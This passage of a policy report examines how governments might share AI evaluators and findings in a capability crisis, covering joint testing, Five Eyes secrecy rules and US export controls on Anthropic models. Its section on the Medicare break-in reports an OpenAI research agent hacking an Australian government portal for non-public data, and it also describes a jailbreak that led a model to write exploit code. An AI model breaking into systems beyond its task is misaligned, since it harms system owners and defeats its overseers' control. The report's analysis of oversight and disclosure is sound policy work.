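| EU AI Office | Yes | Analysis of cyber transcripts |
| France | Yes | New tasks, translation |
| South Korea | Yes | Translation, analysis of cyber transcripts |
| Kenya | None recorded | New fraud tasks, translation, analysis of cyber transcripts |
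| Canada | None recorded | Translation, analysis of cyber transcripts |
| Japan | None recorded | Translation, checks on English annotations |
| United States | Did not take part | None |

Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern, and it is unclear from the records whether either country wanted a different role. Adan and colleagues argue that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Otherwise, they say, an institute can take part repeatedly and still be unable to test anything on its own.

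The present arrangement, in which one institute runs the models, is quick in an emergency and keeps the settings the same. It also works without travel, since Singapore ran the tests and sent the others guides for annotating the results. But an institute that has never run a model in calm conditions is unlikely to manage it in a crisis, and it will be poorly placed to challenge an ally's result. The proposal by Adan and colleagues would probably make ordinary exercises slower, but that seems worthwhile because more governments would be able to check each other's work.

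The American absence is more worrying for a crisis. The United States had helped lead the pilot, and it is home to most of the developers whose models are likely to cause alarm. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. The members may well have worked together privately, but their last public rehearsal as a group was almost 17 months ago and did not include the United States, the most important home government.

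### The US–UK memorandum of April 2024

The British and American governments had begun to cooperate before the Network existed. On 1 April 2024 their technology and commerce secretaries, Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), mostly lists what the partners "intend" to do, which is the usual language of a text that creates no legal obligations.

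The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, including methods, infrastructure and processes. This saves a lot of time later, because two teams that already grade answers the same way do not have to argue about grading during a crisis. The institutes also planned to do joint technical research and to work with other governments on standards.

The US and UK promised at least one joint test of "a publicly accessible model", which was a safe promise because such a test needs no special permission from the developer. The International Network's pilot on Llama 3.1 seems to satisfy it, though Singapore also took part.

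The clause on information would matter most in a crisis. The institutes intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Secrecy rules, export controls and developers' confidentiality terms can therefore limit what they share. The clause helps an official who wants to send a finding across the Atlantic, because the official can point to a minister's signature and knows which office should receive it. It doesn't give either institute a right to information that it could not already have received.

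The governments' weakest promise was about sharing staff. The heading of the US Department of Commerce press release presented "expert personnel exchanges" as a way to develop shared capabilities, but the institutes undertook only to explore them. Donelan was more enthusiastic, and in effect described Britain as the lender and the United States as the borrower. She told TIME that the Americans would be able "to lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, since the British one was already running.

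It is unclear whether any exchange took place. The joint tests that followed do not show that one did, because two teams can test the same model from their own offices and combine the results. A working exchange would be good evidence that the two governments could lend people quickly. Without a confirmed case, a borrower can take the clause only as evidence that both governments once favored exchanges.

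The published summary has no clause on emergencies. It sets no time limit for answering a request and does not say who could approve one at the weekend.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Kimi K3

In late 2024 the two institutes went further than the memorandum required. AISI announced joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The memorandum mentions testing a "publicly accessible model", but the developers let both governments examine these models before release.

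Both tested models are now far behind current ones, and the American institute has since changed its name and priorities. The tests remain the best precedent for joint access because they show that an American developer, the American government and the British government could all agree to it. But the first announcement came more than seven months after the memorandum, and the institutes were working on planned releases, so the tests are weak evidence of what the same parties would do with a week's notice and an alarming result.

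The next joint evaluation that AISI announced on its blog under both institutes' names came in July 2026, though the two may have cooperated less visibly in between. It assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, the institutes published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July (CAISI, 2026). The institutes had taken a week, and governments still had a few days before the planned release of the weights.

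This evaluation is the closest the two institutes have publicly come to rehearsing for a capability crisis. They urgently needed to know how dangerous the model would be once anyone could run it. They tested it on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, and on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks about attacking the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

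| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The exact method used earlier for Mythos Preview gives a range of 0.3% to 44.5% for the true success rate, so one success is weak evidence of the model's reliability. The result on full control is stronger evidence. Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tasks, which puts its true rate below about 9% if the tasks are a fair sample, whereas the leading American models succeeded about half the time. The institutes could reasonably tell ministers that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models.

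Ministers also needed to know that the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. A criminal choosing between the models might therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than its scores suggest.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and the estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone. It was still a very good result for a week's work. It gave a clear comparison and explained how the test network differed from a real one, in a form any ally could read.

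But testing Kimi K3 was politically easy. Its developer was Chinese, so neither government had to protect a domestic company or persuade one to open its systems. The model was already on the market, and both governments wanted to know how it compared with American models. The test shows that the two institutes can find the people, agree on a method and publish quickly, but it offers little evidence about whether the United States would let Britain test an unreleased American model that had alarmed the White House.

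### Agreements between other pairs

Britain has the widest set of agreements. AISI announced a partnership with Inria, a French public research institute, in February 2024, about a month before the American memorandum. Agreements with Canada followed that spring, and with Australia and Germany in early summer 2026. According to Reuters, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, described this in April 2026 as working with other "middle powers" in a field that the United States and China dominate.

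The Australian agreement is the most relevant to a cyber emergency. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), the two institutes will share information on emerging capabilities and study how frontier AI could help both attackers and defenders. AISI published its joint statement with Germany on 30 June, 22 days after Germany decided to set up an institute. The statement gives Britain a link to a large European government outside the Network.

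One agreement, between Australia and Canada, does not involve Britain. The two countries plan to do joint research and exchange information on what the Australian Government calls "methods, tools and evaluations". Australia signed both this agreement and its agreement with Britain before its own institute existed. A government that expects to need help is wise to sign early, but in the first months it has few people who can use what it receives.

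Agreements between two governments have some advantages over the Network in a crisis. Two institutes can agree on a sensitive exchange more easily than ten, and each knows exactly who will see the results. But many of these agreements are with the same team, AISI in London. If AISI lost access to a model, Canada, Australia and Germany would all lose a likely source of findings about that model at once. More agreements like the one between Australia and Canada would help, if both sides can run their own tests.

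### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which goes further towards emergency cooperation than the texts on testing. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, lists six governments and says others could still join. By the next day the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, not including the United States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

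The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and described rapid alerts as essential. But in the details they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it should cover. There is not yet a system for sharing alerts.

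It is also unclear whether a capability crisis would trigger an alert. A laboratory can discover that its new model is able to break into hospital networks without any incident having happened. The signatories did include "other material precursor signals of serious harm", and a sudden jump in capability might well count as one. They would do well to say so explicitly before a crisis occurs.

Only four of the Network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are on the Dutch list. The signatories gave the Network the job of making test methods and results easier to compare, but no role in passing on alerts. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they build it, the repository could help a small institute more than the alerts, because staff could practise on real results beforehand.

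Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, which partly makes up for the absence of the United States. The call covers alerts from companies to governments as well as between governments, so an American developer could in principle warn London or Paris directly, though the White House could ask it not to. The French group CeSIA objected that the call is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadline for building an alert system and no penalty for withholding an alert, and developers agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate".

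### Would the habits hold under pressure?

Supporters of a crisis role for these arrangements can point to existing practice. Several institutes use the same software and have agreed on common settings at least once, and their staff know whom to call. The British and American institutes tested two unreleased models together in 2024, although their memorandum did not require it, and were still working together in July 2026, after a change of government in both countries. Their cooperation has lasted better than one might expect under a memorandum full of intentions. Negotiating a treaty would take much longer than a model stays at the frontier, which is one reason to build on what already works.

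One objection to non-binding texts is that an ally can ignore them when they become inconvenient. The White House's 17-day hold on British access in autumn 2026 supports this objection, because Britain had the oldest and best-tested agreement with the American institute. A newer agreement between smaller partners would probably not protect access any better.

Making the memorandum legally binding would not necessarily have solved the problem. It is between two testing institutes, and neither controls what the White House asks of developers. A binding treaty would have to commit the officials who do, and governments rarely sign away their freedom to act on national security. They would probably insist on an exception, and a crisis over a dangerous model is the kind of case where they would use it.

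The objection is therefore strong for access to closed American models but much weaker for other kinds of help. An institute can lend software on its own authority, and it can usually share grading rules and findings on open models too. The Kimi K3 test shows that two institutes can produce such findings in a week. A modest crisis role built around these kinds of help would be reasonable. The Network could start by running its next joint exercise on a model new to the participants, with a deadline of a few days. Members would learn how quickly Washington answers a request if the Americans took part, or what the other nine can do without them if they stayed away again.

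## Five Eyes and the rules on classified information

The civilian agreements on AI testing provide no secure channel for sensitive findings. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) has had one for decades. Its name comes from a marking on documents that only those five countries may read. In a capability crisis, the five governments could use the alliance's channel to share findings too sensitive to email. But most AI evaluators work outside the intelligence agencies, so secrecy rules may keep the findings from the people best able to interpret them.

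### From codebreaking to cyber security

The alliance grew out of British and American work on enemy codes during the Second World War. On 5 March 1946 the two countries signed a peacetime agreement, later known as UKUSA, on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years. The agreement remained secret until 2010, when the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, published the early texts.

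The 1946 signals intelligence agreement between Britain and the United States covers every stage of the work, from intercepting messages to translating them. The two countries promised to share all their results unless both agreed to an exception. Either could withhold a method if its special interests required it, but it had to tell the other. The published agreements on AI testing contain no promise this strong.

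That promise probably doesn't cover AI evaluations, because UKUSA concerns foreign communications, not tests of an American company's model. The members may have extended the agreement since, but its current terms are secret. Under the published text, Washington wouldn't have to share the results of such a test with an ally.

The members also place staff in one another's agencies. The NSA has a senior liaison officer in London, and GCHQ has one in Washington. Other staff, often called integrees, work inside a partner's agency under its direction, much as secondees do. In 2023 Australia and the United States announced a centre inside Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation where analysts from both countries would work together. These postings show that allies can trust each other's specialists with secrets. But they usually last for years and go to intelligence staff, so they would help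 in a capability crisis mainly if someone already posted understood AI testing.

### How a foreign evaluator gets to see a classified result

Suppose the NSA has run its classified benchmarks on an alarming model and wants a British evaluator's opinion of the results. The evaluator needs a clearance that the Americans recognise, an American decision to release the information, permission to visit, and a room and computer system approved for classified material.

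The clearance can be British, because the two governments have had a general security agreement since 1961 that lets Britain vouch for its own people once it has vetted them. Developed Vetting, the British clearance for regular access to top-secret material, normally requires ten years' residence in the UK, and the more common Security Check requires five. The residence requirements are awkward for AISI because it recruits from an international industry. AISI does not seem to publish how many of its testers hold either clearance.

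A clearance gives its holder no right to see any particular secret. An American official with authority over the test results must still decide to release them to Britain. The US National Disclosure Policy sets the conditions for releasing classified military information, while a separate directive covers intelligence reports. Under the policy, the release must serve American foreign policy and military aims, the recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States would, and the official may release only what the purpose requires. The United States must also gain at least as much as it gives away. This is easy to show when the United States is borrowing evaluators but harder when Britain is, because the United States may then get only goodwill in return.

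Before a visit, the British embassy sends the Americans the evaluator's name, clearance, visit dates and subjects for discussion, usually several weeks ahead. For a longer posting, the host agency also writes a letter setting out what the evaluator may see. An evaluator whose letter covers network attacks might need new approval before looking at the same model's biology results.

Secure premises are a particular problem for AI testing. Staff may read top-secret intelligence only in accredited rooms. Testers can't send classified questions to a closed model unless the developer's servers are accredited too, or the developer installs the model on a classified network. Anthropic and the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency showed in 2024 that such testing is possible, when specialists tested a Claude model in a top-secret environment. But it would be difficult to arrange for the first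 time during a crisis.

Clearances have the longest official times:

| Procedure | Official time |
|---|---|
| British clearance | 25 days for a Security Check, 95 for Developed Vetting (targets in a 2023 National Audit Office report) |
| Australian clearance | 70 working days for access to secret material, 100 for top secret |
| American clearance | An average of 60 days for at least 90% of applications (goal in a 2004 law) |
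| American emergency disclosure to a person without clearance | No waiting period; the disclosing official tells the originating agency within 72 hours if possible, and within 30 days at most |

These are targets, and the American agencies have often missed theirs by months. An evaluator who applied for a clearance when a capability crisis began would probably still be waiting when it ended.

The emergency procedure comes from Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information. The head of an agency may disclose classified information to someone who is not otherwise eligible to receive it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as it can, and the information stays classified. An attack on hospitals carried out with a model's help would probably qualify, but an alarming benchmark score without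 an attack might not, even though testers would be most useful then. The order permits disclosure but does not require it, so an ally cannot insist on it.

A 1995 order allows American staff temporary access to classified information while their vetting continues. The rules on premises also permit temporary secure rooms in an emergency.

If the NSA needs only an opinion on a finished report, it could send the report to GCHQ over a secure network, and a cleared evaluator could read it in an accredited room in Britain. The evaluator would not have to visit the NSA, but the Americans would still have to approve the release.

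### Who may pass a secret on

Under originator control, whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it. An American agency normally needs another agency's consent before giving that agency's secrets to a foreign government. Allies apply the same principle to what the United States sends them. If the NSA gave GCHQ a finding about a model, GCHQ would need the NSA's permission to pass it to Australia, even though Australia is also in Five Eyes, unless a marking on the finding already allowed the transfer.

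Officials make some of these decisions in advance when they mark a document. "NOFORN" on an American document means that no foreign national may see it, whatever their clearance. "REL TO USA, FVEY" allows release to all five members, and "REL TO USA, GBR" to Britain alone. "ORCON" means that even some transfers within the American government need the originator's permission. In principle, a British evaluator could help the NSA with a test and then be unable to read the report because an American colleague had marked it NOFORN.

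Australia's "AUSTEO" marking restricts a document to Australian citizens, while its "AGAO" marking also allows certain agencies to show a document to cleared foreign officials who are on exchange or a long posting with the Australian government. A marking like AGAO for AI evaluations would let a borrowed tester read the results without opening them to every ally.

Originator control causes delays, which are likely to be worst in a crisis, when the originating agency is busy. It is still worth having, because governments would share fewer secrets if they could not control where those secrets went. Authors can reduce the delay by adding a less sensitive version at the bottom of the report, below a "tear line". The recipient can pass that version on without asking. In a report on an AI model, the secret part might describe the attack, and the part below the line might list the software that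 hospitals should update.

### When an ordinary test result becomes secret

Most government testing of AI begins as unclassified work, but it can produce secrets. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, provided they can describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do.

A tester at CAISSI, which handles unclassified evaluations, might ask a new model to look for flaws in a common piece of network software. If the model found one, the tester would normally tell the software's maker. But a colleague from the Department of Defense might recognise the software as part of a military supply network, and the two facts together would reveal a weakness in a government system. If the tester has no authority to classify information, the order requires them to protect it as if it were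 secret and send it to an agency that has that authority. The agency has up to 30 days to decide whether to classify it, which could be longer than the crisis.

A British evaluator on the same project might lose access to the finding at that point. The testers can reduce the risk by describing the flaw in one document and where the government uses the software in another. An ally can then receive the first document alone, unless the flaw itself is too sensitive to share. Even if a finding is unclassified, the rule on deemed exports may require an export licence before a foreign evaluator can see the technical details.

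The US executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, controls or has produced. A developer's own discovery usually falls outside it, even if the discovery is dangerous. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts that information no matter who produced it. But an agency can classify its own analysis of what a company tells it, and the company may agree to keep the rest confidential.

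### What the five countries agreed on AI in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about frontier AI. They expected frontier models to exceed industry predictions and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They gave familiar advice to install security updates faster, limit access to important systems, replace unsupported software and rehearse for incidents. They also encouraged organisations to use AI for defence.

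The statement was useful to a company that still thought of AI as a distant risk, but it offered much less to a government in a capability crisis, because the agencies did not commit to sharing testers, test results or access to models. They called their partnership "deep and transparent" and stressed the importance of sharing information about cyber threats. That information could include findings about a model, but the agencies did not mention such findings.

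Six officials signed the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, which lists their parent agencies. Five work for signals-intelligence agencies, and the other was the acting head of CISA, the American civilian cyber agency. AISI and CAISSI did not sign. That makes sense for advice on patching, but it means the statement did nothing to connect the intelligence agencies with the civilian testers.

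The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers went somewhat further when they met in Sydney in August. In their agreed text, they committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security" (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026).

The ministers did not specify whether the access was for governments, companies that defend important networks, or both. They set no deadline, and the purposes they gave were innovation and security rather than independent testing. A British official could reasonably cite the commitment when asking for a model, but an American official could just as reasonably reply that it was about cooperation with industry. The commitment did not prevent the White House's 17-day hold on British access that autumn.

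The ministers committed to even less on which models governments should worry about. They "discussed" which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny", but did not publish a list or agree what the scrutiny would involve. With a shared list, the five governments would not have to argue about the warning signs in the first days of a crisis. The ministers also compared lessons from their national AI exercises. A joint exercise would have been better, because it would have shown whether a finding could get from one country's testers to another country's ministers.

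### The Medicare break-in

By the time of the Sydney meeting, an American AI agent had already broken into an Australian government computer system, and the government did not know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, a harmless task, without the usual safeguards. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Three days after the break-in, the head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre signed the Five Eyes warning about AI, presumably without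 knowing about it.

OpenAI discovered the break-in during a later review of billions of agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the break-in for nine days.

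| Period in 2026 | Length | Who could have raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI, if it had noticed sooner |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI or Services Australia |

So 83 of the 92 days passed before anyone in the Australian government could have known, and OpenAI knew for the last 29 of those 83 days. The ministers met in Sydney about two weeks after OpenAI found out. The company said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026), but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Other Australian bodies were also affected, including the Victorian health department. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help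 work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

Five Eyes appears to have played no part in how Australia found out. Accounts of the incident do not suggest that the US government knew before Canberra did, so it may have had nothing to pass on. Secure networks between the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate could not help while the information was still inside a company in California. For incidents like this, requiring developers to report quickly would help much more than improving the channel between governments.

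The Australian government reached a similar view in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. The review recommended that Australia consider requiring AI developers to report safety incidents within a fixed time. It also recommended exploring secondments and staff exchanges with the developers, who know most about how their models behave. A secondee at OpenAI might have heard about the break-in weeks earlier, though the company would probably have asked them to keep it confidential.

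The last nine days were Australia's own responsibility, and an ally could have helped during them. According to PM&C, officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications at first. The incident procedures worked well for malicious hackers but not for an agent that had broken in while doing research. AISI had caught agents misbehaving in the lab that August, so its staff in London could have told the Australians by phone how unusual the break-in was. The call would not have needed a clearance or a classified network, but someone in Canberra had to know whom to call and why it mattered. The Australian AI institute was among the bodies that had not yet been told about the incident.

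### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, Five Eyes members shared secret information about AI with each other. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about new discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Cryptography protects online banking, private messages and software updates, among other things. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

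VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the US government had been talking privately with the developers since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that their work on the relevant mathematics was going much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. By his account, the administration asked them to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed the reports of a pause.

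Britain, at least, was told about the discovery. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, told journalists that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He also distinguished it from research Anthropic had published that Monday on a theoretical quantum attack on the newer encryption standards. His certainty suggests that he knew a good deal about the finding, but it is less clear whether British mathematicians had checked it or he was relying on the NSA.

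The date when Britain heard is not public. If the NSA told GCHQ in the summer, the channel worked very well and Britain had months to prepare. If it told GCHQ only a day or two before the announcement, Britain got little more than advance notice of it. The NCSC responded on the day of the announcement. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to the American advisory, and the NCSC urged organisations to keep to its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The quick, orderly response suggests that Britain had some warning, but the NCSC would not have needed months to write it.

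The evidence for the other members is weaker. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Australian agencies also called for faster migration, but they could have done this after reading the American announcement. Whether Canada and New Zealand received a classified briefing is also uncertain. The Americans did brief at least one private company. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had been told something and called it "a big deal", according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). The public record does not rule out that Cloudflare was told before some of the allies.

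Originator control would explain how the British handled questions. Whitehouse declined to name the affected algorithms and said that questions about who made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". A British minister could therefore have known the threat was real but not been free to tell a bank which of its systems were at risk.

The NSA partly got around this in its advisory by giving instructions without the reasons. YAC News reports that the agency told administrators to list every algorithm they use and to flag all but two of the elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects common in encryption. It also told them to move their servers to a newer version of the protocol that secures web traffic. An ally with no access to the secret could follow the same steps. But outsiders cannot judge how urgent the work is, so some will put it off.

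Keeping the details secret seems reasonable, because a description of the weaknesses could help an attacker and replacing the world's encryption takes years. But on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found the weaknesses independently of each other. Others might therefore find them too, so secrecy will probably allow less time for replacing the encryption than the NSA would like.

### Five members, and mostly intelligence agencies

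In the cryptography case, Five Eyes handled a finding that the civilian institutes could not have handled safely. The finding reached an ally through a secure channel and, as far as is known, did not leak. The alliance is also likely to matter more as American testing moves towards the NSA, because GCHQ has a far better chance than AISI of learning what the NSA finds. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. That is a slight overstatement, since the Energy Department has nuclear specialists, but he may well be right about cyber attacks.

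That is also the main obstacle to lending evaluators. Intelligence agencies have excellent mathematicians and hackers, who were the right people in the cryptography case. Judging a new model also requires people who know how to get the most out of it, how to grade its answers and how to tell whether it has detected that it is being tested. Many of Britain's specialists in this field work for AISI, which is part of the science department. The NSA's finding has to pass from GCHQ to AISI before they can comment on it, and either a marking or a missing clearance can prevent that. In the Australian case, even unclassified news travelled slowly between agencies of the same government.

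Five Eyes also excludes six of the International Network's ten members, including Singapore, one of the network's most active testers. Some of the six have their own agreements with the United States on protecting classified information (Japan's and the EU's date from 2007), so the United States could choose to share a classified finding with them. But it would have to decide each case separately, without the habit of sharing that Five Eyes has built up since 1946.

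The alliance cannot easily work around the United States either. The most alarming models are usually American, so the NSA will often originate the most important findings and can decide which allies receive them. Five Eyes is probably the fastest secure way for Washington to get help from its allies or have them prepare, but if Washington withholds the model, the other four members can share only what they already know.

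## Export controls on access to a model

A British evaluator with the right security clearance may still be unable to use an American model, because the developer may need an export licence before it lets a foreigner log in. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted 18 days and had no known exception for allied governments. It depended on a reading of export law that no court appears to have ruled on.

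### How using a model can become an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad, including civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export licence is the bureau's permission for a particular export.

In the simplest case, an export means sending a controlled item out of the United States. The regulations also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Heal Security notes that the June order applied to all three.

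Under the "deemed export" rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" in the United States has legally exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The term "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there, so it includes AISI and presumably most of its staff.

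Several legal commentators doubt that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. If it does, Anthropic letting an AISI tester log in from London would be an export, and letting the same tester log in during a visit to Washington would be a deemed export. If AISI gave the login to an Indian colleague in London, that would be a deemed reexport to India. If it passed the account to GCHQ, that would be a transfer within Britain.

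BIS usually announces its controls in published rules, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally involves. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

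An ally may get no warning that a letter is coming. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). American diplomats therefore had no formal chance to speak up for Britain.

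### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

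The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access for anyone else still required a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

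On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Accounts differ on who regained access and when. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the return of Mythos 5 to 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written that day, says the company had already restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations after the approval of 26 June. A University of Surrey press release says that the controls ended on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*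 shows that Lutnick had announced their end the day before.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners | Open to the public |
| 12 June | Closed to all users | Closed to all users |
| 26 June | Licence requirement ends for listed organisations, which regain access by 30 June | Still closed |
| 30 June | Controls end for everyone, but international partners are still waiting | Controls end |
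| 1 July | No confirmed return of international partners | Open to the public worldwide |

The end of the licence requirement did not immediately restore allies' access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its 30 June announcement that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. It added a note on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored", but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the same talks as continuing on 2 July.

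### No known exemption for allies

AISI helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the same testers use the model.

The exemption of 26 June almost certainly did not help them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it covered more than 100 institutions, including companies and government agencies, all American. Anthropic and Chatham House also described the exempt institutions as American. The annex does not seem to be public, so a quiet exemption for one ally is possible, but Semafor found that governments outside the United States did not know when they would get access.

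Under the second letter, a British citizen who worked for a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but a British government evaluator in London could not. The letter may not have covered a British secondee at a listed American agency either, because it exempted the agency's "foreign national employees", and secondees are not usually employees of the host agency.

The EU had even less time with the model. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos 5 in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order ended that access within days. ENISA did not begin its tests until September, though the order was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

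The order also made it harder for the United States to borrow evaluators itself. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

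In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer describes two ways to judge a case like this. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer points out that the first approach requires deep, current knowledge of other models. AISI has that knowledge and was already familiar with Fable 5's safeguards.

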